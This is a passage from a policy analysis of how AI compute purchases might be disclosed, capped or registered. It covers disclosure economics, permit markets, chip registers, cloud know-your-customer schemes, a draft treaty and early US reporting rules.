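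An advisory limit can also encourage developers to acquire more compute than they otherwise would. Four developers that would each have stopped at 25 million TPP would hold 100 million between them. If all four come to treat a limit of 40 million as the accepted amount and expand to 39 million each, they will hold 156 million while staying within the limit. Their investors might even ask why a company at 25 million has not expanded closer to the limit.

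The same figure can also give false reassurance. A developer with plenty of cash might safely owe for 60 million TPP, while a start-up might be unable to pay for 10 million. A supplier that assumes any company below the limit can pay could then lend to the start-up without checking. The body could reduce both problems by publishing ranges instead of a pass or fail, or by setting the figure in proportion to each company's revenue. Either change would require more information from developers. There appears to be no record of anyone trying an advisory limit on compute purchases, so the strength of these effects is a matter of judgement.

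### Tradable permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a cap on the total compute that developers may use for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Each developer would need permits for its share and could buy them from others or sell those it didn't need. The permits would cover use rather than purchases, though purchase records could help auditors check how much compute a developer had available.

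Permits have value only if the cap is lower than the total compute developers want to use. Suppose four developers each want to use 25 units. Under a cap of 120, there are permits to spare, so nobody will pay for one. Under a cap of 80, the developers are together 20 units short, so permits have a price, and developers that gain least from additional compute sell to those that gain most.

The European Union set too loose a cap when it opened its carbon market in 2005, and the price of permits crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47 percent. The article does not separate the effect of the permits from other causes, such as cheaper renewable energy.

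Christoph would also adjust the number of permits a developer needs according to independent safety evaluations. With a multiplier of 0.8, a developer would need only 20 permits to use 25 units of compute. This rewards spending on safety, but it also loosens the cap. If all four developers earned that multiplier, they would need a total of 80 permits for the 100 units they wanted. A cap of 80 would then no longer limit anyone, and the price of a permit would fall to zero unless the regulator lowered the cap.

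A binding cap gives developers a reason to hide their compute, because every unreported unit saves them the price of a permit. Christoph relies on random audits and escalating penalties to deter this, and acknowledges that developers might split their workloads to stay below the threshold for a high-stakes run. Developers with permits to sell would want rivals who hide their use to be caught, since hidden use lowers demand for permits, but they usually wouldn't know about those rivals' contracts.

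## Why a firm would disclose its purchases, and why it would not

A developer that must buy permits for its compute saves money by hiding compute. Without such a charge, hiding compute can hurt a firm more than reporting it, because outsiders infer bad news from silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this inference leads almost every firm to disclose, a process economists call unravelling.

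### How silence comes to mean bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. They know that the seller has counted the apples and can't lie, but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even without competitors.

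*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters.

Suppose five AI developers hold 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 chips. Regulators and campaigners focus more on large holders, so each developer would rather look small. Outsiders know the five amounts but not which developer holds which, and they assume that any developer that doesn't disclose holds the average for those that don't.

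Suppose five firms hold 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 chips, and each wants to look small. Outsiders know these figures but not which firm holds which amount. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average, 30,000. The firms with 10,000 and 20,000 can look smaller by disclosing, so they do. The remaining three average 40,000, so the firm with 30,000 discloses too. The last two average 45,000, so the firm with 40,000 also has a reason to disclose. That leaves only the largest firm silent, and outsiders can work out its holding without a report.

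### What outsiders can check

The argument works only if outsiders can verify the statements. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the argument relies on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. A firm can prove that it holds at least 10,000 chips by showing them to an auditor. Proving that it holds no more than 10,000 is much harder, because it must show that it has no others at any site, under any name or with any cloud provider. A developer that wants to look small therefore has a harder task than Grossman's apple seller, who can prove his count by opening the box.

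Grossman suggests that when proof is too expensive, a seller can offer a guarantee instead, such as a promise to pay if a car breaks down. A developer could similarly deposit money that it would forfeit if an inspector found undeclared chips. The deposit would cost an honest firm little, but it would deter a false claim only if inspectors had a reasonable chance of finding the chips.

Unravelling also requires outsiders to notice a firm's silence and assume the worst. Anthropic's first public filing, which redacted the total, gives a rough test. If large commitments worry investors, sceptical readers should have assumed a figure at the top of the plausible range. The two estimates from that time were 42 and 10 percent below the figure the company later disclosed. This is weak evidence against unravelling, because an estimate built from known contracts will be too low even if its author suspects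 there are more.

### When disclosure has a cost

Reporting takes staff time and legal advice, and it may help rivals. Suppose that for each of the five developers, these drawbacks are as bad as appearing to hold 8,000 more chips. A firm now discloses only if its holding plus 8,000 is below the average holding of the silent group.

| Firms still silent (thousand chips) | Average | Who discloses next at no cost | Who discloses next at a cost of 8 |
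|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 10 and 20 | 10 and 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 30 | 30, since 38 is below 40 |
| 40, 50 | 45 | 40 | Nobody, since 48 is above 45 |
| 50 | 50 | Nobody | Not reached |

In the example, the three smallest firms report and the two largest don't, so the scheme misses the firms it is most meant to cover, which together hold 90,000 of the 150,000 chips. Outsiders can still work out that these two firms hold 40,000 and 50,000, but only because they knew the five amounts in advance.

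In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to a model of this kind. In his model, a higher cost means that news must be better before a firm discloses it, according to the summary in Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001). In the example, a cost of 12,000 would also keep the firm with 30,000 chips from reporting, and at a cost above 20,000 no firm would want to report first.

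The example has a second stable outcome. If outsiders expect only the largest holder to stay silent, they take silence to mean 50,000 chips, so the firm with 40,000 prefers reporting, at an effective 48,000, to staying silent. Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that models with a disclosure cost can have several stable outcomes, and shows that firms prefer the one with less disclosure. A register that began with wide participation might therefore keep a large member that it could not have recruited later.

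Smith also notes that disclosure doesn't change what outsiders believe on average, so firms as a group lose the money they spend on it. When three of the five developers report, outsiders credit them with 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 chips, and the other two with 45,000 each. The average is still 30,000, and the industry has paid for three reports without looking any smaller. So a trade association could oppose a register that some of its members would choose to use.

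### Doubt about whether there is anything to report

Firms may also stay silent without penalty if outsiders aren't sure they have anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information that rivals couldn't use. In the version Smith sets out, some managers have no information and can't prove it, which gives managers with bad news an excuse to stay silent.

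Suppose a developer is equally likely to hold any of the five amounts, and outsiders see a one-in-five chance that it has no total it could prove, perhaps because its subsidiaries buy separately. If firms with 40,000 or 50,000 chips always stay silent, outsiders estimate a silent firm's holding (in thousands) as

(0.2 × 30 + 0.32 × 45) / (0.2 + 0.32) = 39.2

Here 0.32 is the chance that a firm has a figure and is hiding it. The firm with 40,000 chips looks slightly smaller if it stays silent, while the firm with 30,000 looks smaller if it reports. Disclosure is now free, but the result is the same as when it cost 8,000.

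Such doubt is more plausible for a group of cloud companies with unclear ownership than for a well-known AI laboratory. Smith suggests that the cost of disclosure is the better explanation where managers clearly have the information, and cites research showing that firms often redact contracts they must include in securities filings. Anthropic's redacted total fits that pattern.

### When size is good news

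Many investors see a large supply of compute as a strength. If the five developers care only about impressing investors, the order of disclosure reverses. Disclosure still costs 8,000. The firms with 50,000 and 40,000 disclose first, because even after the cost they exceed the average of 30,000 that investors would otherwise assume. The firm with 30,000 follows, because its 22,000 after the cost is more than the 20,000 investors would then assume. The firm with 20,000 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 12,000, less than the 15,000 average of the last two firms.

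This helps explain why AI companies announce large compute deals in press releases but don't publish complete lists of their contracts. Boasts about large purchases are also easier to back up, because a company only has to prove that it bought at least as much as it claims.

Milgrom's paper includes a second model that fits these announcements. In it, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. Suppose a developer with ten contracts announces the three largest, for 12,000, 9,000 and 7,000 chips. Readers can infer that none of the other seven exceeds 7,000. The total could be from just over 28,000 to 77,000, which is far too wide a range for a register.

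Announced values can also overstate what a firm will receive, because some deals are conditional, including about a quarter of Anthropic's commitments. A tally built from press releases would count conditional deals at full value and omit unannounced ones.

The same announcement reaches investors and regulators. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a firm that wants to impress one audience without provoking another may disclose only moderate values. Suppose disclosure is free and investors value a firm at one point per thousand chips. A regulator inspects any firm it believes holds more than 45,000 chips, and an inspected firm loses 25 points. In one stable outcome, the firms with 30,000 and 40,000 chips announce their holdings and the other three stay silent. Outsiders then estimate that each silent firm holds about 26,700 chips. The largest firm is again missing from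 the public record, even though investors value size, because it gets 26.7 points by staying silent and would get 25 if it announced and was inspected.

### What rivals do with the figures

Disclosure also changes how firms compete. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The probability that state i beats state j is

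e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them.

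The model has three information settings. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or the other's. In the second, each knows only its own, and in the third, both capabilities are public. The first is never more dangerous than the second, because a state that doesn't know its own capability is reluctant to take risks. Developers know their own chips, so a register can only lead to the second or third setting.

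Making capabilities public can raise or lower safety, depending on how far apart the states turn out to be. If the gap is large, the weaker state has little chance of catching up, so the leader can be careful. If the gap is small, both cut back on safety. When even the smallest lead decides the race, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the technology completely safe, while a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

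When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak. They take more risks because they expect their rivals to be ahead, and they may still win. Whether public or private information is safer depends mainly on m. In the main simulation, with η = 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that.

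The paper illustrates both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the United States overestimated the Soviet missile programme and rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented that race. But when the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that a close rival was ahead, the United States sped up its satellite programme. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, and nobody has measured m for AI.

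The model suggests that a compute register should publish tallies while progress is uncertain and luck matters, and keep them confidential once a small advantage in chips could settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races may become more decisive as research advances, as happened with the atomic bomb. Publication can't be undone, which favours keeping the figures confidential at first, or at least delaying publication until they are out of date.

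Publishing only the industry total is a compromise that hides each firm's holdings better when there are more firms. If there are two developers, each can subtract its own chips from the total and learn exactly how many the other holds. If there are five developers with 150,000 chips in total, a firm with 50,000 learns that the other four hold 100,000 between them, but not whether its closest rival has 40,000 or 26,000.

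The model fits firms imperfectly. Chips are only part of capability, and developers already estimate each other's holdings from outside evidence, so a confidential register would not exactly recreate the private setting. Emery-Xu and colleagues also take the information setting as given and leave voluntary disclosure to future research.

### Objections that firms can raise

A record of purchases can reveal trade secrets. The size and timing of an order hint at when a developer will train its next model, and the choice of chips hints at how. Delaying publication helps protect short-term plans. But a lease that starts in two years is sensitive until then, and delayed publication comes too late for a regulator that wants to know about a training run in advance.

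*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes the general trade-off between secrecy, which protects a system but prevents outside oversight, and full disclosure, which may expose proprietary technology. It suggests independent audits as a compromise. For compute, an auditor could read a developer's contracts and publicly certify only that the total was below a stated amount. Rivals would learn little beyond that, but everyone would have to trust the auditor to have found all the contracts.

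Disclosure can also weaken a buyer's position with its suppliers. A cloud provider that knows a developer has 5,000 chips arriving next month and needs 15,000 can charge more for the other 10,000. Suppliers have a similar worry, because a customer who sees another's discount will ask for the same. A register of capacity can avoid this by leaving out prices, but a register of payments has to include them, so it needs a neutral holder that doesn't trade in compute and doesn't show suppliers individual contracts.

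Disclosing locations creates a security risk, since thieves, spies and saboteurs could use a list of where large clusters are. Most of that risk disappears if public reports give only a country or region. But export control officers need exact sites, and a body that holds every address becomes a more valuable target than any one developer. It could reduce this risk by storing addresses separately from quantities and names, though that would slow its checks.

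Competition law raises a different problem, because rivals who know each other's planned capacity can coordinate to hold back capacity and keep prices high. Reporting to a public agency that keeps the data confidential is much safer than reporting to one another. A limit that developers set jointly is riskier than either, since EU law expressly covers agreements between companies that limit production, technical development or investment.

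American guidance for health care, issued in 1996, gave firms fairly clear conditions for pooling data. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of it. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. The five developers would have exceeded the 25 percent limit, because the largest holds 33 percent of the chips and the second largest 27 percent. In a market this concentrated, aggregation alone may not hide the biggest buyers' purchases.

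Legislators could instead create a safe harbour, an exemption for companies that report in a prescribed way. Congress passed one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. For compute, legislators would have to specify whether the safe harbour covered only the reports or also a common voluntary cap. If it covered only the reports, a company could still be sued for joining the cap.

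### Paying for disclosure

A reward lowers the net cost of reporting. In the five-firm example, the firm with 40,000 chips stays silent because disclosure would make it look like a holder of 48,000, compared with 45,000 if it says nothing. A benefit worth slightly more than 3,000 chips would persuade it to report, and outsiders could then infer the largest firm's holding. The body may not need to persuade the largest holder, provided that outsiders know which firms to expect reports from.

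The prospect of a faster export licence could persuade a firm to disclose its purchases. If a licence for 10,000 chips arrives 60 days sooner and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the buyer gains $36 million in rental value (10,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours × $2.50). But faster licensing appeals only to firms that need a licence. US export rules also discourage firms from withholding information, through a presumption against data centres that do so.

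Public buyers could favour suppliers that report their compute purchases. Tomei and colleagues treat procurement, insurance and investors' due diligence as ways for markets to reward responsible development, and they list compute allocation as a target for standardised disclosure. They don't claim that market pressure is enough alone. A procurement preference has little effect on a developer with few government customers, and insurers will discount premiums only if compute figures help them predict claims.

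Reduced penalties can give a firm that has already broken a rule a reason to report itself. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that the state can charge offenders who do so slightly less than the penalty they would otherwise expect, without weakening deterrence. Suppose an unlawful chip sale carries a fine of $100 million and the authorities detect one sale in five, so the expected fine is $20 million. If a firm that confesses pays $19 million, confessing is cheaper than waiting, and a firm deciding whether to make the sale still faces almost the same expected fine. The authorities can concentrate on firms that haven't confessed.

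The calculation changes if the firm can't pay the full penalty. A distributor with $30 million in assets expects to lose only $6 million by staying silent, so it won't confess if that means paying $19 million. A discount also gives no incentive to firms that have broken no rule, including most buyers in a purely voluntary scheme.

Competition authorities use a stronger version against cartels, in which the first member to confess can escape the penalty altogether. The same rule for compute could give the buyer and seller in a hidden deal a reason to distrust each other, as fear of default does in Leitner's mechanism. It would help with cash sales, where the seller otherwise has nothing to fear from the buyer. Two firms that expect years of profitable trade might still stay silent, especially if they think detection is unlikely.

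Penalties for not reporting can also change what outsiders infer from silence. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that firms disclose good news less when they risk lawsuits for hiding bad news. If developers with more than 45,000 chips faced penalties for not reporting, outsiders could reasonably infer that a silent developer had no more than that. Small developers would then have less need to report, which would reduce the number of filings without hiding the largest firms.

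### Disclosing only if rivals do

A developer may be willing to disclose on the condition that its rivals do the same. Suppose two developers would each lose 8 points by revealing their holdings and gain 12 by learning the other's. Each gains a net 4 points if both disclose, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does. They can solve this by giving sealed reports to a neutral third party that opens them only when it has both. A developer that signs up then loses nothing if its rival refuses. However, competition authorities worry about this kind of exchange, in which rivals learn each other's capacity.

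If only a regulator or the public receives the reports, firms can still use the condition to avoid being the only one under scrutiny. But the condition can interfere with unravelling. Suppose the five developers, who again want to look small and face a cost of 8,000, agree that no report takes effect until three have signed. The firms with 10,000 and 20,000 sign. If the firm with 30,000 also signs, the scheme takes effect, and the cost leaves the firm as badly off as if it appeared to hold 38,000. If it refuses, nobody discloses and outsiders still assume it holds 30,000, so it refuses. The two largest firms have even more reason to refuse.

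With a threshold of two, the scheme starts with the two smallest firms. Outsiders then estimate 40,000 chips for each firm that hasn't disclosed, so the firm with 30,000 joins too.

Firms sometimes follow one another in disclosing information, even without a formal condition. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, give the example of Citibank, whose report on defaults among its Third World loans led other banks to make similar announcements. They describe these announcements as attempts to influence the banks' market valuations. A large developer that published its compute total might put similar pressure on its rivals, particularly if they shared investors.

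## Registers proposed for AI chips and cloud computing

If developers agreed to disclose their purchases, someone would still have to receive and check the reports. Researchers have designed schemes for this that range from a voluntary non-profit register, which a few chip makers could start by agreement, to a treaty that would oblige states to declare every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s.

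### A non-profit register of owners

The Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD) is a proposed international non-profit that would record who owns every chip capable of playing a significant part in training a high-risk AI model. The GPU in its name stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

A chip's record would begin at the factory, where the manufacturer would give the chip a unique identifier and report that identifier to the register. Most manufacturers already issue serial numbers, but these may be easy to remove or copy. A better identifier would be a cryptographic key locked inside the chip, which could sign messages to prove that the chip was genuine. A separate component that does this costs less than a dollar, while an AI chip costs over $40,000. However, the key would have to be built into the AI chip's own silicon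 so that nobody could swap it out. The proposal recommends starting with ordinary serial numbers rather than waiting for better chips.

Under the proposal, the buyer of a chip would have to confirm the sale, for example within a week. Otherwise the seller could claim to have sold chips that it had kept. A buyer can prove that it has the chips by having them sign a message, but a seller cannot prove in this way that it no longer has them. Preferably, the seller would confirm the sale too, which would catch mistakes and make it answerable for false entries. Each company would prove its identity once, when it opened an account, and would have to name the people who ultimately control it.

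The register would stop tracking chips that went to low-risk owners, such as a gamer who buys a graphics card, and keep only a reference such as the shop's order number. If an AI developer later bought up such cards, it would have to register them again. For rentals, the customer would authorise its cloud provider to make entries on the customer's account. The provider would give the start date within a week and the end date once it was known. Owners would also report destroyed, lost or stolen chips. Companies usually resell old chips, so a report of thousands destroyed might justify an investigation.

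### What would make owners register

A treaty could oblige states to enforce registration, national regulators could fine companies that ignored it, and suppliers could cut off repeat offenders. The proposal's most original incentive, and possibly the easiest to set up, is a refundable deposit. The chip's maker would deposit perhaps 5 percent of the price, and whoever owned the chip would get back a fifth of the deposit each year for five years. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000 and each yearly refund $400.

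Suppose a data-centre operator sells 160 of these chips after two years. The buyer can claim the remaining three instalments, worth $192,000 in total, only by registering as the new owner. If nobody claims them, the authorities will investigate the last registered owner, so the operator also has a reason to make sure the buyer registers. The deposit therefore gives both parties to a cash sale a motive to report, which the fear of default in Leitner's model can't do.

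The motive is weak, though, because the remaining deposit is only $1,200 per chip, which a buyer with something to hide may gladly give up. The operator could also keep claiming instalments for chips it had secretly sold. Inspectors would check chips at random and confiscate part of the deposit for a false entry, but if they checked one chip in twenty each year, the expected loss would be at most $60 per chip, and after five years there would be no deposit left to confiscate.

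A larger deposit would be harder to ignore but would tie up more money. Even at 5 percent, a start-up that bought 10,000 chips would have $20 million tied up if the makers passed on the cost. This could discourage new companies, a risk acknowledged in the proposal. Companies at only one stage of the supply chain need to agree to the deposit. But a chip designer that stayed out could charge less, so all the main designers would probably have to join.

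The proposal would make the register public by default, although it also considers limiting access to governments or approved researchers. Publication would defeat Leitner's mechanism, which depends on buyers and sellers fearing each other, but OHGOOD doesn't rely on that fear. Publication would also create risks. Thieves might combine the entries with ship and aircraft tracking to find valuable shipments, and a state that discovered how far behind it was might rush to catch up. The proposal suggests delaying publication to protect shipments and exempting small purchases to protect privacy.

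In the proposal's online discussion, one reader objected that such a register would help only if most of the danger came from large data centres and training runs, which the reader doubted. The proposal's author replied that large companies would probably build models with advanced misalignment (goals that conflict with human interests) before individuals could. They disagreed mainly about whether someone might find a much more efficient way to train AI, which would let small groups overtake large companies. The author conceded that a register would do little about people who adapt existing models for harmful purposes, since that needs far fewer chips.

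### Plans that chip companies share with the government

A chip company can also report how it checks its customers without naming them. Grunewald and Fist ask Nvidia and other exporters to write detailed plans for extra checks and share them confidentially with BIS (the US export control agency), other officials and committees of Congress. BIS would periodically verify that the companies were following their plans and, if necessary, read the records of past customer checks.

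A plan might include measures that some chip companies reportedly already take, such as verifying customers' addresses, asking how and where customers will use the chips, forbidding resale by contract and letting employees report smuggling anonymously. Grunewald and Fist doubt that these measures are enough, because most smuggling probably happens after distributors have sold the chips. They therefore want Nvidia to demand similar checks from its distributors and, if necessary, stop supplying those that refuse.

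No law would require any of this. The incentive is that widespread smuggling could lead the US government to extend its export ban to the countries that smugglers use, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. Grunewald and Fist also argue that Nvidia can afford the checks because American demand is strong enough to absorb any chips it withholds from risky buyers. But they admit that the effect on companies' competitiveness is unclear. From the plans, BIS would learn how carefully each company sells its chips, but it would not get a count of purchases.

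The same authors want chips to be able to show roughly where they are. A server at a known location would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because the network may be busy. Exporters could ask buyers to run this test within a month of shipment. The test could confirm the location listed in a register, but not who was using the chip.

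### A directory for checking training runs

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers were following rules on large training runs. Firmware, the software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the chip's work. An inspector could later read the snapshots and require the developer to show that each one came from a permitted training run. The scheme needs a directory of chips and their owners, because inspectors can't examine chips they don't know about.

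Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If the directory lists all 10,000, an inspector who checks 44 at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99). If the directory omits those 1,000, the inspector can check all 9,000 listed chips and find nothing wrong. Because the snapshots only show what listed chips did, complete records of sales and transfers are needed to show that the list is complete.

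Later work has put less trust in the chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would begin with human inspectors in declared data centres, because they consider the security of current chips too weak. They think mechanisms able to withstand a competent state would take another two to five years to develop.

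### Cloud providers as record keepers

A directory of owners doesn't show who rents the chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify any customer whose computing passed a threshold. The provider would record the customer's directors, ultimate owners and general purpose, without looking at its data or code. It would keep most of this information to itself and report only customers who matched a list of warning signs, such as strong links to a country of concern, an unclear source of money or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. An ordinary American developer could therefore pass the threshold without being reported to the government.

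Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The government would review the figure regularly, because better algorithms can achieve the same result with less compute.

They expected providers to know about most large users in advance, since an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team. If a customer's needs were uncertain, the provider would keep a running total, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. At 100 percent it would cut off any customer it had not yet verified.

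If the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the H100s achieve 40 percent utilisation, a customer with 2,000 chips triggers the second warning, at 80 percent of the threshold, after 117 days and reaches the threshold about 29 days later. If the customer has 8,000 chips, the provider has only about a week after the second warning.

The total also includes the compute developers use to run experiments and refine their methods, so Egan and Heim estimate that it could be two to four times what the training run itself needs. A customer might therefore pass the threshold while training a model with only a quarter of the threshold amount.

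Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share information so that they can catch customers who split their computing among several providers. They could possibly do this by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. The providers would still have to add up how much computing those customers used. Egan and Heim also ask the competition authorities to publish guidance on whether such sharing is lawful.

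To enforce the scheme, they propose penalties for providers that deliberately ignore it, possible rewards for whistleblowers, and a power to order a provider to stop serving a customer. They prefer this to banning all Chinese customers from American clouds. Cloud access, unlike an exported chip, can be withdrawn at any time.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider role for cloud providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Besides keeping records, providers would protect customers' models from theft, verify what customers were doing and restrict access for those who broke the rules. A provider might hand over most records only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation, but a regulator could demand immediate reports of large training runs.

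Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use billing and basic technical data to tell training from everyday use and to estimate how much compute a job consumed. Providers would need access to a customer's code and data to tell what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

Egan and Heim had left for further research whether the rules should cover technology companies that run AI in their own data centres. The 2024 paper includes these companies. Otherwise a company could escape the rules by not counting itself as a customer. Including them widens the coverage but weakens the check, because such a company would be keeping records about itself.

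Debate over export controls has since moved towards keeping similar records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how much compute users accumulate and what they do with it. Managing accumulation requires a running total of each user's compute. The institute warns that such restrictions involve trade-offs between national security, innovation and commercial competitiveness.

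### Compulsory registration of chips

Before the 2024 US election, the research organisation Convergence Analysis assessed a rule that would require manufacturers to register high-end AI chips with BIS and owners to report every transfer. Registering new chips would be fairly simple, because Nvidia and AMD held over 95 percent of the market. Tracking chips abroad would be much harder, because the United States had never required two foreign organisations to report a transfer between themselves.

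Convergence Analysis suggested extending the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Companies that failed to report could lose access to American supplies, including future chips. The organisation expected allies to object to such extensive American monitoring. It also predicted an immediate fall in smuggling, though this had not been tested, and warned that BIS might not have the money to enforce the rule.

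Grunewald and Fist propose a narrower rule alongside their voluntary plans. Anyone who initiated a transfer of more than 100 controlled chips involving a foreign company or location would have to notify BIS within a month. Those who didn't would face heavy penalties and could be added to the Entity List. Grunewald and Fist believe BIS could introduce the rule without new powers or a larger budget.

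If a Malaysian data-centre operator bought 800 chips, rented out 480 and later sold 160, BIS would receive notices of the purchase and the resale, but apparently not of the lease, which changes neither the owner nor the location of the chips. A buyer might also avoid notification by buying the chips in lots of 100. The rule would not cover a sale between two American companies within the United States.

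### Declarations between states

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go furthest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Owners would have to declare to their own government any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, and governments would send a register of these clusters to an international technical body.

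Each register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. Governments would submit it within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the international body would have to approve the move. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored facilities. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

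The threshold is based on how long an undeclared cluster would need for a forbidden training run. The treaty would require approval for runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. At 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit precision, 16 H100s would reach the lower figure in about a week and the higher one in two years. If the limit were 160 chips, an undeclared cluster could reach the higher figure in about ten weeks.

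To check the declarations, authorities would compare them with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Each government would see the full records for its own country, while international inspectors might examine only samples. The comparison amounts to a subtraction:

unexplained chips = chips sold into the country − declared chips − chips certified destroyed − small permitted holdings

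Suppose the records show that 100,000 chips were sold in a country and none were later exported. If owners declare 88,000, inspectors have certified that 2,000 were destroyed, and small holdings are estimated at 6,000, then 4,000 are unexplained. That figure doesn't show who has them, or even that anyone is hiding them, because the estimate for small holdings could be 4,000 too low.

The subtraction also depends on records that a government might control, such as those of a domestic chip maker. The draft therefore adds monitoring of chip production, starting at fabrication, so inspectors would not have to rely on sales records alone. Smuggled chips are harder to deal with because the records may place them in the wrong country. Scher and colleagues propose satellite images, interviews, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice to find what is missing or wrong in the records.

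The proposal's own timetable suggests that the smallest clusters would be difficult to register. It projects that authorities will register clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day and those of about 100 by day 100, but clusters of about 16 only in the second year, well beyond the 120 days in the treaty text.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. In their illustrative path towards it, the United States and China would begin with voluntary steps, making limited declarations about chips and later exchanging annual confidential reports on data centres and important AI systems. States could check the declarations against their own intelligence before any limits took effect.

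### Comparing two reports of the same contract

These proposals differ in how many parties report each deal. Grunewald and Fist's notification rule requires only the party that initiates a transfer to report it, whereas OHGOOD would prefer confirmation from both. Two-sided reporting lets the body compare the buyer's account with the seller's.

| Sale | Seller reports | Buyer reports | What comparison reveals |
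|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Any difference in quantity, date or price |
| B | Yes | No | The buyer omitted a purchase, or the seller invented a sale |
| C | No | Yes | The seller omitted a sale, or the buyer's report is wrong |
| D | No | No | Nothing |

For example, both parties might report sale A, only the seller sale B, and only the buyer sale C, with 1,000 chips in each sale. A body that required reports from only sellers or only buyers would learn of 2,000 chips. With reports from both, it would learn of all 3,000 and know which companies to question about B and C. Both sides must identify the contract in the same way, because a buyer that reports under a subsidiary's name could make one sale look like two, each reported by only one side.

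Statisticians can estimate how many sales are missing from both the sellers' and the buyers' reports by comparing the two. Suppose 900 sales appear in both sets of reports, 60 only in the sellers' and 30 only in the buyers'. If each side forgets to report independently of the other, about 60 × 30 / 900, or 2, further sales are missing from both. The estimate covers only accidental omissions, because two companies that agree to hide a sale don't leave it out independently. They could hide 200 sales and the estimate would still be 2.

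An inspector could still detect Sale D if the register records stocks as well as sales. The seller's entry would continue to list the 1,000 chips, but the inspector would find them missing from its premises. If the seller had instead secretly leased the chips to a customer, the inspector would find all 1,000 at their registered location.

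## What the law has required of compute buyers and sellers

No government has set up a complete register of AI chips. The United States has come closest, through a series of narrower reporting requirements that began in 2023. Most never took full effect, and those in force since November 2026 concern exports.

### Quarterly reports on models and clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

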